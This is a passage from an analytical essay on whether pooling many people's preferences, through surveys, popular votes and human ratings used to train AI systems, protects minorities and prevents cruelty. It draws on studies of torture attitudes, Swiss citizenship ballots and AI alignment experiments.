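In Afghanistan, 83% called torture wrong, yet 39% would allow it when it might produce useful information. People there accept torture more readily when it has a purpose, much as people were more willing to take money for shocks to a stranger when a charity was involved. In Palestine and China, fewer people endorsed torture on the second question than on the first. Some people may have read "part of war" as a description of what happens in wars, which they could accept without approving of it.

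Yemen's figures are somewhat suspect. All 802 respondents called torture wrong and strongly agreed that the wounded have a right to health care. Such uniform answers probably partly reflect how the interviews were conducted, or what people thought was safe to say on the telephone during a war.

At first sight, living through conflict both increases and reduces opposition to torture. In the ten countries affected by armed conflict, 71% of people called torture wrong, compared with 64% in the other six, but 43% would allow the torture of a captured combatant, compared with 33% in the other six.

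These group figures depend heavily on the weight given to each country. If every country counts equally, the averages for allowing torture are 31% and 25%, and the first falls to 27% without Nigeria. The averages for calling torture wrong become about 69% and 73%, which reverses their order. The survey gives little reason to think that experience of war shifts people's views on torture in a consistent direction. It does show that the choice of weights, which a developer would also have to make, can change what a pool of countries seems to prefer.

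In an ICRC survey, 78% of respondents in conflict-affected countries said it was wrong to attack enemy combatants in populated villages or towns if this would kill many civilians, compared with 50% in the other countries surveyed. This may be because people who can imagine themselves in the village find such attacks harder to accept, but the countries also differ in many other ways.

Support for torturing captured combatants rose from 28% in 1999 to 36% in 2016, but the comparison is weak because the surveys covered different countries and respondents in 1999 were asked whether it was true that combatants "cannot be subjected to torture", which may have reminded them of the rule.

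In 2016, the pollsters told respondents who would allow torture that a UN convention ratified by 159 countries bans it. 37% of them said this changed their opinion, and 59% said it did not. If everyone in the first group switched to opposing torture, support would fall from 36% to about 23%. Some may only have given the answer they thought the pollsters wanted, so the lasting effect is probably smaller.

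### Is deserved suffering enough?

People who support torture for information see it as a means to an end, whereas people with a retributive preference want wrongdoers to suffer even if no good follows. The legal philosopher Michael Moore argues that most people, on reflection, share the view that guilty people should suffer because they deserve it, and that this alone is enough to justify punishment.

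Bauer and Poama (2020), in *Does suffering suffice?*, tested both claims in an online survey of about 900 people. Participants first read about a rape case and judged whether justice had been done. The researchers examined whether these judgements depended on the offender's suffering, on his moral change (his willingness to make up for the crime), or on both. If suffering is enough, it should make the punishment seem more just, and moral change should not be needed.

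Participants then described the most important aim of punishment in their own words and ranked five aims, including preventing crime, rehabilitating offenders and giving them what they deserve. Finally, they rated from 0 to 10 whether criminals deserve to suffer even if it benefits nobody.

Bauer and Poama conclude that their results seem to refute the claim that retributive views are widespread, and they found mixed support for the claim that suffering is enough. Their test of the first claim favored Moore, because retribution only had to be the most popular aim, even without a majority. Participants had also just read about a violent crime, which might have made them more punitive.

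This is fairly good evidence that most people in such a sample do not punish mainly to make offenders suffer. They may still want this to some degree, since someone who punishes mainly to prevent crime can also be pleased that a rapist suffers.

### Extreme suffering without end

In a survey described in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, David Althaus and colleagues looked for a much stronger retributive preference. They asked adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia to rate their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale. The first was that if hell did not exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever." The second was that the world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, and the third was that the participant would create such a system if they could.

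Because people may agree with such statements carelessly, the researchers also used a stricter measure. It counted only people who agreed with a statement, chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should experience unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of all people deserve such pain forever.

| Statement | Agreed: US and UK | Agreed: China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey | Stricter measure: US, UK and Pakistan | Stricter measure: China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
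|---|---|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 18–20% | 51–57% | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 13–18% | 39–53% | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 15% | 35–52% | 7–11% | 16–23% |

In Pakistan, 51% of respondents agreed with creating hell, 25% agreed and also chose "Forever", and only 10.5% met all three conditions. A majority vote on the simple question would therefore favor creating hell, despite the low support on the stricter measure.

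Careless answers are a serious concern, because only 1,084 of the 3,082 participants passed the researchers' checks on attention, honesty and consistency, and in Pakistan only 13% did. But carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the stricter figures. Someone who clicked at random would agree with a given statement three times out of seven, choose "Forever" from the 11 possible durations one time in 11, and nearly always give a share of at least 1%. The chance of doing all three is about 4%.

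Another worry is that some people always choose the far end of a scale. To remove many of them, the researchers also asked what share of people deserve extremely happy lives, and excluded anyone whose answers for happiness and endless pain added up to more than 110%. A smaller sample of 748 people who passed tougher checks gave similar, though somewhat less retributive, answers.

The differences between countries are much less certain. With an average of about 180 participants per country, a figure of 12% could easily be off by five percentage points. The simple agreement figures also come from two recruitment websites, one for the United States and Britain and another for the other four countries. Among American participants, 39% of those from the first site were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% of those from the second, so some of the apparent differences between countries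 may be due to the websites.

People may also have answered a simpler question than the one they were asked. Althaus and colleagues suggest that someone reading quickly may notice only that the question is about evil people, and answer that evil people are bad. Few will have considered what unbearable pain would be like after a thousand years. Even so, more than half of participants said that at least 1% of humanity, which is more than 80 million people, deserves such pain forever.

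Majority rule and preference learning would suppress a view held by 10% to 25% of people, but bargaining might not. The survey respondents who held this view wanted hell only for people who deserve it, so they would threaten fewer people than the 1% in Yudkowsky's example would, but they are a much larger group.

### Surveys about a future with less suffering

Other surveys seem to show the opposite. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* describes a 2017 survey in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, asked 14,866 people what a future civilisation should strive for. Minimising suffering was the most popular aim, but only about a third ranked it first, well short of the large majority that advocates of pooled preferences might hope for. People who answer such an organisation's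 survey may also be unusually interested in the future.

The same article describes research by Lucius Caviola and colleagues on imaginary civilisations. Participants preferred smaller unhappy populations to larger ones and larger happy populations to smaller ones. As the numbers rose, the first preference grew stronger, while the second weakened and eventually reversed. In a pilot study with 172 people, participants on average wanted about 100 happy people for every unhappy one before they would create a new world.

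These answers suggest that many people care a lot about preventing large-scale misery. They are consistent with the survey about hell, because the questions about civilisations described people who had done nothing wrong. Someone could want a future with almost no suffering and still make an exception for the wicked. To find out how many people hold both views, researchers would need to ask the same people both kinds of question and specify whether "as little suffering as possible" includes the suffering of murderers.

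### What would make an endorsement stable

If people's endorsement is stable, they should express the same view a month later, when the questions come in a different order, and when the statement is reversed so that they have to disagree with it. Researchers could also replace "evil people" with a particular offender and ask how many years of pain he should endure, or ask participants to give up some of their payment to support their choice.

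In the tests researchers have run, support for bombing is fairly unstable, since asking one other question first moved it by 11 percentage points. Support for torture is firmer, because most supporters kept their view after learning about the ban. A smaller share of people supported creating hell in the United States and Britain than in Pakistan, but more than half of those who did also met the stricter conditions, compared with about a fifth in Pakistan. These tests don't show whether the remaining hostility would survive long, informed reflection.

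People who say they oppose harming others may still choose to do it in a particular case. In Carpenter and Montgomery's survey, about 80% of people agreed that targeting civilians is always wrong, yet 46% of those who answered that question first then preferred a strike that did so. Even if everyone who did not agree chose the strike, at least 26% must have chosen it after saying such attacks are always wrong. If a developer had asked these people to vote on principles for an AI constitution, a ban on attacking civilians would have passed easily, but nearly half would have picked the recommendation that broke the ban if asked to compare two recommendations about this war.

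## Real votes: what changes when a council decides instead of the electorate

Swiss voters have also endorsed a principle that some of their earlier votes contradicted. In *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?*, Hainmueller and Hangartner (2013) cite a 2008 poll in which 88% of Swiss voters agreed that citizenship decisions must not discriminate by country of origin. But until 2003, voters in some Swiss municipalities decided by secret ballot which foreign residents could become citizens, and country of origin influenced them more than anything else they read about an applicant.

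### Voting on a neighbour's citizenship

An immigrant who wanted a Swiss passport normally had to live in the country for 12 years and then apply to their municipality. Federal and regional authorities checked the applicant's residence and criminal record, and local officials interviewed the applicant about language, finances and familiarity with Swiss customs. In most places, a citizens' assembly or an elected council then made the final decision.

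A few dozen municipalities held a secret ballot instead. Some weeks beforehand, voters received a leaflet describing each applicant, typically including age, job, education, country of origin and how well they spoke German. Voters then chose yes or no for each person, and anyone with a majority of yes votes became Swiss.

Hainmueller and Hangartner collected the leaflets and results for 2,429 applications made between 1970 and 2003 in 44 of these municipalities. Because they had the same information as the voters, they could compare applicants who looked alike on paper except for where they came from. On average, 37% of voters chose harm, which here means voting to refuse someone citizenship. The share ranged from 12% in Stansstad to 58% in Wangen, two places of similar size less than 80 kilometres apart.

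The table shows how much each characteristic changed the share of no votes when the others stayed the same. The figures for origin are relative to applicants from richer northern and western European countries.

| Applicant | Change in no votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| From the former Yugoslavia | +14.6 |
| From Turkey | +13.3 |
| Had been unemployed | +5.6 |
| Ten more years in Switzerland | −1.8 |
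| Highly skilled job instead of a low-skilled one | −2.6 |
| "Indistinguishable" from a Swiss person, according to officials | −3.1 |
| Excellent German instead of sufficient German | −1.1 (could be chance) |

At that rate, an applicant from the former Yugoslavia would have needed about 83 more years in Switzerland to cancel out the penalty for origin.

Majority rule then magnified the penalty, as it tends to when opinion is closely divided. Coming from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia raised an applicant's share of "no" votes by about 14 percentage points, but it raised the probability of rejection, which averaged 24%, by about 30 points.

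The penalty was about as large in bigger municipalities as in smaller ones. Few voters in the bigger municipalities could have known an applicant personally, so gossip about particular applicants is unlikely to explain the penalty.

Some voters may have used an applicant's origin to guess how well that person had settled in. If so, a good job should have reassured them more when the applicant came from a group they had doubts about, and it did. A highly skilled job cut the penalty for people from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia from about 13.5 points to about 8. Hainmueller and Hangartner attribute roughly 40% of the penalty to such guesses and 60% to prejudice.

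That division is only approximate, but dislike of particular groups clearly played a part. The penalty was 20 to 30 points in the municipalities most hostile to immigration and 3 to 10 points in the least hostile. It also grew from about 6 or 7 points in the 1970s and 1980s to 15 to 18 after 2000, by which time many more people had arrived from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia. Meanwhile, southern Europeans became a smaller share of immigrants, and voters came to prefer them to applicants from richer countries.

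These votes are easier to reconcile with the 88% in the poll than they look, though Hainmueller and Hangartner see a sharp contrast. People may well hide their prejudices from pollsters. But a penalty of 15 points means that at least 15% of voters would have treated two otherwise similar applicants differently, and a minority only slightly larger than the 12% of people polled who did not endorse the principle could have produced it, especially since turnout was only about 40%. The poll also covered the whole country, whereas the 44 municipalities contained about 4% of its population.

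### The court rulings

In July 2003, the Swiss Federal Court ruled that secret ballots on citizenship were unconstitutional. Rejected applicants had a right to appeal, so whoever rejected them had to give reasons, which voters don't do in a secret ballot.

Many more municipalities decided at citizens' assemblies, usually by a show of hands. They tried to comply by treating any objections raised at the meeting as the reasons for a rejection. In 2004 the court accepted this only as a temporary solution. Several cantons (Swiss states) then required elected councils to decide. About 600 municipalities switched in all.

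In *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (2019), Hainmueller and Hangartner treated the rulings as a natural experiment, an outside event that changes people's circumstances much as an experimenter would. They followed about 1,400 municipalities from 1991 to 2009. When citizens decided, about 20 of every 1,000 eligible foreigners became Swiss each year. Switching to a council added about 12 more, a rise of roughly 60%, with a margin of error from 44% to 79%. The effect grew with time, and by their estimates the rate more than doubled within three years.

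Courts and cantons dictated when municipalities switched from popular votes to councils, and the researchers could compare each municipality with itself before and after the switch. Comparing municipalities that had councils with others that had popular votes would prove little, because they could differ in many other ways. Applications took three to five years to reach a vote, so a rush of better-qualified applicants could not explain the sudden rise.

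Other checks also support a causal reading. In the five years before the switch, naturalisation rates in these municipalities showed no unusual trend. Rates in municipalities that did not switch showed no unusual rise around the time of the rulings. The switch also did not affect a separate procedure for people married to Swiss citizens, which the federal government handled.

The result has held up well under newer statistical methods. *A Practical Guide to Counterfactual Estimators for Causal Inference* (2021) reanalysed data from 1,211 of the municipalities and estimated a rise of 1.77 percentage points, compared with 1.34 using the original method. One test suggested that the municipalities already differed before the switch, but that test can pick up trivial differences in a dataset this large, and the other tests found no problem. *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends* (2023)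 applied several other methods to the Swiss data, and all of them also estimated a rise.

### Why councils accepted more people

Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia gained most from the switch, while southern Europeans gained little or nothing. The effect was large where many people voted for the Swiss People's Party, which campaigns against immigration, and close to zero where few did.

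Hainmueller and Hangartner argue that council members could be just as prejudiced as the people who elected them and still reject fewer applicants. A council has to explain each rejection, and a court can review its reasons if the applicant appeals. Swiss law allows a council to reject someone for poor language skills but not for being Turkish. The same law applied in principle to voters, but nobody could enforce it against them.

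The researchers interviewed municipal secretaries, the officials who run local administrations. Of the 37 who offered an explanation for the rise, 25 said the duty to justify rejections played a major role. One recalled that assemblies had sometimes turned down flawless applicants because people were venting their frustrations.

Court appeals provide a more direct test. In the cantons of Bern and Zurich, councils that saw many successful appeals in one year had naturalisation rates about 40% higher the next year than councils that saw few. Unsuccessful appeals made no difference, which suggests that councils were responding to the courts' decisions and not just avoiding paperwork. Where citizens still voted, successful appeals had no clear effect, but those data came from only 35 municipalities, too few to show that voters responded less than councils did.

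A rival explanation is that politicians are more tolerant than voters. Hainmueller and Hangartner reply that this would have helped all groups about equally, but that doesn't follow under majority rule. Suppose 30% of voters would reject an Austrian and 55% would reject a Kosovar. If council members were 10 points more tolerant of both, only the Kosovar's result would change, because the Austrian would have been approved anyway. More tolerant politicians could therefore also produce the largest gains for the least popular applicants.

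The appeals are better evidence for the legal explanation, since tolerance alone would not make a council more generous after courts overturned its decisions. Both explanations may be partly right.

Secrecy seems to have mattered less in these votes than in the games where players could destroy each other's money. Players were much more destructive when their choices were hidden. But after councils took over, naturalisation rates rose by 80% in municipalities that had used secret ballots and by 72% in those that had used citizens' assemblies. This may be because a player in the open version of the game faced the victim's disapproval, whereas someone who raised a hand against a Turkish applicant may have been surrounded by neighbours who agreed.

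Having to justify a choice reduced harm in both settings. Groups of players destroyed much less when they had to discuss and defend what they did. In Switzerland, however, the duty to give reasons came together with effective court review, so the study cannot separate their effects.

### American votes on civil rights

Researchers have argued for decades about whether popular votes are generally bad for minorities. Gamble's *Putting Civil-Rights to a Popular Vote* (1997) examined more than thirty years of American initiatives, which are laws that citizens propose and then vote on directly. She hypothesized that such votes promote majority tyranny because they lack the filters of representative government. *Do Popular Votes on Rights Create Animosity Toward Minorities?* summarizes her results as showing that initiatives restricting minorities' civil rights passed at a much higher rate than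 others. California's voters, for example, repealed fair access to housing and barred illegal immigrants from public services.

Other research on California points the same way. Dyck and Lascher found 15 state initiatives from 1946 to 2016 that aimed to restrict minority rights, but only one that aimed to expand civil rights. Hajnal and Louch report in *Are There Winners and Losers?* that Latino and Asian American voters were considerably less likely than white voters to be on the winning side of measures about race or ethnicity.

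Bruno Frey and Lorenz Goette replied to Gamble in 1998, as did Todd Donovan and Shaun Bowler. Both pairs are among the researchers who doubt that popular votes systematically suppress minorities. Counting wins and losses can mislead, partly because the measures on a ballot are not a random sample of what voters might be asked. Sponsors are likely to choose proposals they expect to win. Legislators can also refer constitutional amendments to voters, as Donovan notes in a later article, so a popular vote against a minority may begin with politicians.

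The bigger problem is that counting popular votes doesn't show what a legislature would have done with the same proposals. Hainmueller and Hangartner criticize the research on both sides for this, and their Swiss study is valuable because it makes that comparison. It shows that popular votes did more harm to one minority in one kind of decision. This finding is narrower than Gamble's hypothesis but much better supported.

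### When the public did better

Elected governments have also harmed minorities without a referendum. In a 2005 article that Hainmueller and Hangartner quote, the economist John Matsusaka notes that legislatures passed almost all of the Jim Crow laws, which imposed racial segregation in the American South, and that elected leaders interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War. These examples show that representatives don't reliably treat minorities well. They don't show that the public would have done better, because nobody held a referendum on internment.

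Cases where voters and politicians took opposite sides are more informative. Matsusaka (2025) describes successful ballot campaigns in American states to secure abortion rights and expand Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Some state legislators responded by trying to make ballot measures harder to use. People disagree about whether abortion is a harm, so the Medicaid votes are the clearer example of voters choosing to help people in need.

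Swiss voters also declined to take back their power over citizenship. After the court rulings, the Swiss People's Party collected enough signatures for a national vote on restoring municipalities' full discretion, including secret ballots, and removing the right to appeal. In 2008, 64% voted against it, even though 47% agreed in a poll that year that the Swiss people must decide who becomes a citizen. Many people who would refuse a particular applicant may still want a rule that stops their neighbours from refusing applicants unfairly.

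Outcomes also depend on which group a vote affects. *Majority tyranny due to popular votes?* (Vatter and Danaci, 2010) concludes that Swiss popular votes do not consistently harm or protect minorities, and that the result depends largely on how far people see a group as outsiders. *Who supports minority rights in popular votes?* (Vatter, Stadelmann-Steffen and Danaci, 2014) analysed 39 Swiss votes on minority rights and found that better-educated voters gave noticeably more support to extending the rights of lesser-known cultural minorities, but that education made no difference when a proposal would take rights away. Pooling the preferences of better-educated people might therefore increase support for new minority rights without making existing ones any safer.

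### From exclusion to cruelty

Refusing someone citizenship harms them by excluding them, which is far from physical cruelty. Rejected applicants kept their residence permits and could go on working and using health services. But they could not vote or hold certain public jobs, and any children they had later would not automatically be Swiss. A voter could impose this without imagining anyone in pain, so these ballots are weak evidence of how many people would vote to have someone hurt.

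According to *When the Death Penalty Goes Public*, opponents of capital punishment lost 25 of the 28 American popular votes on whether to have it over the past hundred years. Most voters were evidently willing to endorse killing people they thought deserved it. However, the count includes no comparison with votes by legislatures, so it doesn't show whether they would have chosen differently.

Pooling preferences protects people least when they have no vote, and the Swiss applicants had none on their own cases. Moving the decision to a council helped them, even though they still had no vote, because a court could check the council's reasons against a constitutional ban on discrimination. Some researchers want rights to limit AI systems in a similar way.

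People who compare chatbot responses are more like the Swiss voters than the council members. They can usually choose a response without explaining why, and anyone disadvantaged by the choice cannot appeal. A developer could ask them for reasons, but the Swiss evidence supports asking only if someone checks those reasons and can overturn a bad decision.

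## AI systems trained on the pooled ratings of many people

The behaviour of a system trained on people's ratings depends heavily on how far the raters agree about harm.

### How much raters agree

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) collected 15,000 ratings from 100 Americans, who each rated how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were. The scale ran from 0 (for example, asking about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (for example, asking how to traffic children across borders). A language model had written many sets of requests, each running in 11 steps from harmless to plainly harmful. The researchers aimed to take 64% of the sampled requests from the three middle steps and only 2% from the two ends, so the results exaggerate how much people disagree about ordinary requests.

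People gave higher harm ratings to requests that involved harm to children, self-harm or crime, and lower ones to requests whose likely effects were psychological or social. Features of the request explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. Traits of the rater explained only about 2%, or 7% with combinations of traits included. Raters who used social media often or had encountered more abuse online saw more harm, while men, liberals and people with more education saw less.

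Swapping one demographic group of Americans for another would therefore change the average rating little, but individuals still differed a good deal. After seeing 100 of a person's ratings, the language model GPT-4.1 predicted that person's other 50 with an average error of 19.6 points. When it saw the group's average ratings instead, the error was 25.4 points, or about a quarter of the scale. Some of that error comes from the model, but a single pooled standard still fits many people badly on borderline requests.

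Raters from different countries may disagree more. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, found only eight safety datasets that recorded both where raters came from and details such as age and gender. They sorted the raters into cultural zones using a long-running international survey of values. In six of the eight, a rater's zone helped predict their ratings even after the analysis allowed for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. The effect was small, accounting on average for about 5% of the differences between raters.

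Groups that differ little on average can still disagree about particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups by whether their values are more traditional or secular and whether their people prioritize security or self-expression. About 10% of the items were probably unsafe according to exactly one group. For instance, all five raters from a traditional group objected to an angry comment about the Catholic Church, while none of the eight from a secular group did.

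That 10% figure depends on lenient criteria. On most of the graded scales, the researchers counted any rating above "completely safe" as unsafe, and a stricter statistical threshold lowers the figure to about 3%. The group with traditional values and a priority on security also accounted for 484 of the 915 items that only one group considered unsafe.

Saakyan and colleagues recommend recruiting raters from more cultures. This would get the objections into the data, but the majority could still outvote the people who object. Suppose there are four equally large groups, and 80% of one group and 20% of each of the others would rather the chatbot declined a request. Overall, only 35% want it to decline. Preference learning with a penalty weight of 0.1 would make a model that initially declined half the time decline only about 0.2% of the time, despite the first group's objections.

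### Pooling the same ratings in different ways

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how different ways of pooling ratings affect a trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through a paid research website and told them that their answers would help train future models. Each person rated five chatbot responses to prompts about gender. The responses came from a model without safety filters, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

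The raters scored each response for toxicity and four other qualities on a five-point scale. About three people rated each response, and their scores differed 85% of the time. That figure counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as different scores, and three people answering at random would differ 96% of the time. A better guide is a standard measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For toxicity, it was between 0.33 and 0.44 within the demographic groups the researchers examined.

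They then trained seven small models on the toxicity ratings, using a method that learns directly from pairs of better-rated and worse-rated responses. To compare ways of handling disagreement, they prepared the ratings in five different forms. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses from 0 to 1. The table shows how far the average score fell compared with the same models before training:

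| How the researchers combined the ratings | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every individual rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings of each response | 0.229 |
| Took the most common rating | 0.158 |
| Used one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Kept only responses with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than keeping only the most common one. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is useful information that majority voting discards.

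But averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping them all, even though an average doesn't show who disagreed with whom. The benefit may have come from information about how strongly people objected. The comparison of rating scales also suggests this. The fall in toxicity shrank from 0.242 to 0.225 when the researchers reduced the five-point ratings to three points, and to 0.198 when they reduced them to two.

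Ties may explain why the majority vote did little better than a single rater. With three raters and five possible scores, all three can easily give different answers, and the researchers then chose among the tied scores at random. In ordinary preference learning, annotators choose between two responses, so three of them always produce a majority. The 53% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much would be lost by using majority labels there.

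Who did the rating mattered less than how the researchers combined the ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. That difference is less than half the gap between models trained on every rating and models trained on the majority rating. Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, but the 18% is a difference in odds. If a woman had a 50% chance of giving one of the higher toxicity ratings, a man would have had about a 45% chance.

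The researchers also trained models for emotional awareness, or the ability to recognise a user's feelings. Models trained on liberal raters' answers scored slightly higher than models trained on conservative raters' answers, and models trained on White raters' answers scored slightly higher than models trained on Black raters' answers. In all these comparisons, the stricter raters produced the better-scoring model. Women had rated responses as more toxic than men had, while liberal and White raters had rated them as less emotionally aware than conservative and Black raters had.

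The scores warrant some caution. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with GPT-4o-mini about 85% of the time, which is reasonable but leaves room for bias. Saakyan and colleagues found that four other language models could not reliably predict what different cultural groups would consider unsafe.

Toxicity is also a narrow kind of harm. The raters' instructions defined it as rudeness, disrespect, threats or attacks on particular groups. A courteous answer that helped someone stalk a former partner could score close to zero for toxicity. The experiment is good evidence that pooled ratings can make a model less abusive, but much weaker evidence that they can stop it from helping people hurt others.

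### Self-driving cars in 107 languages

Researchers can also give finished models the same moral choices as people. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) put dilemmas based on the Moral Machine to 19 models in 107 languages. The models included GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-4o Mini and several versions of Llama, Gemma, Phi and Qwen. The researchers measured six of the preferences from the original game, such as how often each model spared humans over pets or the young over the old.

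Only three models, all from the Llama 3 family, came within about 25 percentage points of the human figures on a typical preference. GPT-4o Mini was furthest away, mainly because it tended to give the same kind of answer every time. For example, it always spared humans over pets, whereas some people chose the pets. Models did about as well in languages with few speakers as in widely spoken ones.

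This measure penalises decisiveness. Suppose that 70% of people favour one side on all six preferences. A model that always followed the majority would be 30 points away from them on each one, and would score worse than the three best models. Preference learning would turn a 70% majority into almost exactly that behaviour. A poor score can therefore mean either that a model exaggerates what most people want or that its preferences differ from theirs. Jin and colleagues found signs of exaggeration in the models furthest from people, which tended to favour women, the young and those of high status more strongly than people did.

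Newer models are somewhat closer to the human figures. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model versions, nearly all released in 2024 or 2025, on up to 10,000 scenarios each. Larger models and models that reason at length before answering were closer to people. A tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by only about 21%. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. After allowing for size, Takemoto found no clear effect of release date.

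Larger and newer models also seem to answer less variably. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that older models such as Llama 2 often had a substantial chance of choosing either option in a dilemma, while GPT-5.1 and other recent models usually strongly favoured one. The paper suggests that the likely cause is preference training, which penalises non-committal answers. This is compatible with Takemoto's result. If people save the younger person 75% of the time, a model could match that rate by always saving the younger person in three-quarters of the scenarios and never in the rest.

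A model whose preferences are closer to people's is not necessarily safer, though. One that matched the Moral Machine's players perfectly would also value an executive's life above a homeless person's.

### Who gets the kidney

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, compared how people and nine AI models choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. This is a much simplified version of a choice hospitals face. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-R1 and three versions of Gemini, the newest of which was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

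When the patients differed in only one respect, models usually chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker to receive the kidney, as most people did. Their choices matched people's less consistently when the difference was in number of dependents. Most people chose the patient with more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the one with fewer.

The models differed more from people when considerations conflicted. People generally cared more about age than about drinking, but would still choose an older patient over a young heavy drinker with a history of cancer. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. In another set of cases, models matched people closely where more than 90% of people agreed, but often went against the majority where people were divided.

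The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across 14 choices, about 17% of people's answers were for the less popular patient. When the researchers asked each model the same questions 60 times, between 0.2% and 6% of its answers were. One person asked 60 times would probably be consistent too, so this doesn't show that a model is more rigid than an individual. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would consult a single model repeatedly, where it might otherwise have heard many people's views. That seems right, and it means a minority's view could disappear from thousands of decisions at once.

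People could also flip a coin instead of choosing. They did so fairly often, but the models hardly ever did, even when the researchers reworded the option.

Training four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people improved their predictions of the same people's other decisions. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%. When the training data included coin flips, the models evidently learned how often people hesitate but not what makes them hesitate. They began to flip coins, but mostly on decisions where people had not, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which a person had.

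All the models in these comparisons now have successors, which may choose differently. The comparisons also involve unavoidable harm, where somebody dies or goes without a kidney whatever the model does. They show whose interests a model puts first, but not whether it would refuse to hurt someone when doing nothing would avoid the harm.

### Asking the public to write the rules

Developers have also asked the public about rules instead of individual responses. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. They cast more than 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements and agreed on most of them. They were divided over whether an AI system should put the common good or individual liberty first, and neither rule went into the final set of rules.

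About half of the ideas in the public's rules overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's rules and later added a principle about disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible responses to difficult prompts, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The rankings largely matched the document. Where they differed, OpenAI changed the document in some cases and kept its position in others.

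In both consultations, people mostly supported rules that a cautious company would have written anyway. This mildly supports premise 1, but people can endorse a general rule and still choose to break it in a particular case, as many did in the survey about Iran. The companies also kept control over which of the public's views to adopt, so neither consultation shows what would have happened if the public had voted for something cruel.

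### Ratings with rules on top

Commercial chatbots learn from both human ratings and developers' rules. Ali and colleagues point out that small groups of developers often set the norms, and that a written constitution can set principles in advance without resolving public disagreements. When a chatbot declines to help someone humiliate a former friend, the refusal may come from the raters' distaste, from a company rule that the public didn't vote on, or from both.

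In the trolley experiments, many models, particularly newer versions, refused to say whom a car should save, so Jin and colleagues began the answer for them with the words "it should save". They also altered four models to suppress refusals more thoroughly, and the altered models' choices were closer to people's. Safety training had apparently moved these four models away from what people would choose. That may have been an improvement here, since declining to rank lives by sex or status is a defensible answer that the Moral Machine never offered its players.

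The experiment by Ali and colleagues comes closer to testing pooled preferences alone. It started with models whose makers had removed or left out the usual safeguards, then trained them only on people's ratings. Toxicity fell under all five methods of combining the ratings. But the raters were paid to judge text, had no conflict with anyone it might hurt, and gained nothing from a toxic answer. Most people in the earlier experiments also avoided harm under those conditions. The good behaviour of commercial systems is even weaker evidence that pooled preferences are safe, because their developers did not rely on those preferences alone.

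## Proposals to filter or limit pooled preferences

Company rules are one way to stop harmful preferences in the pool from reaching an AI system. Economists and philosophers have proposed other ways, some long before anyone trained a chatbot. Some proposals would discard or correct certain preferences before counting them, while others would limit which decisions depend on the count.

### Leaving out hostile preferences

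The economist John Harsanyi was a utilitarian who thought that what is good for society depends on people's preferences. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, he excludes preferences based on "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", but still counts the other preferences of people who have them. He argues that utilitarians help others out of general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot create a duty to help that person hurt someone else out of malice.

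In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin (2010) points to the same weakness in plain utilitarianism. Because it counts only how much satisfaction an outcome produces, it gives no basis for distinguishing between feeding a starving man and indulging his sadism.

This filter makes the most difference when a crowd enjoys the suffering of a few. Suppose 1,000 people would each gain 1 point from watching one person lose 500. A plain utilitarian sum comes to +500, so the spectacle counts as an improvement. Harsanyi's version leaves out the crowd's enjoyment, so it comes to −500.

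Real preferences are harder to sort. Harsanyi notes that the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who wanted to disregard all illegitimate interests, gave no clear test for identifying them, and Harsanyi doesn't offer one either. A man who enjoys torture is an easy case. But a man who wants to kill his brother's murderer, or a survey respondent who wants a hell for evil people, would say he wants justice, so a filter that relies on people's own accounts of their motives will let these wishes through.

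A stricter filter could remove every wish that someone suffer, whether or not that person deserves it. It could still allow prisons, because it would count the wish to be safe from violent people. This filter seems better, but it would override the sense of justice of many people who don't think of themselves as cruel.

An ordinary wish about one's own life can also contain hostility toward others. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) separately treats personal preferences that rest on preferences about other people. For example, someone who wants to live on a quiet street may mean a street without immigrants.

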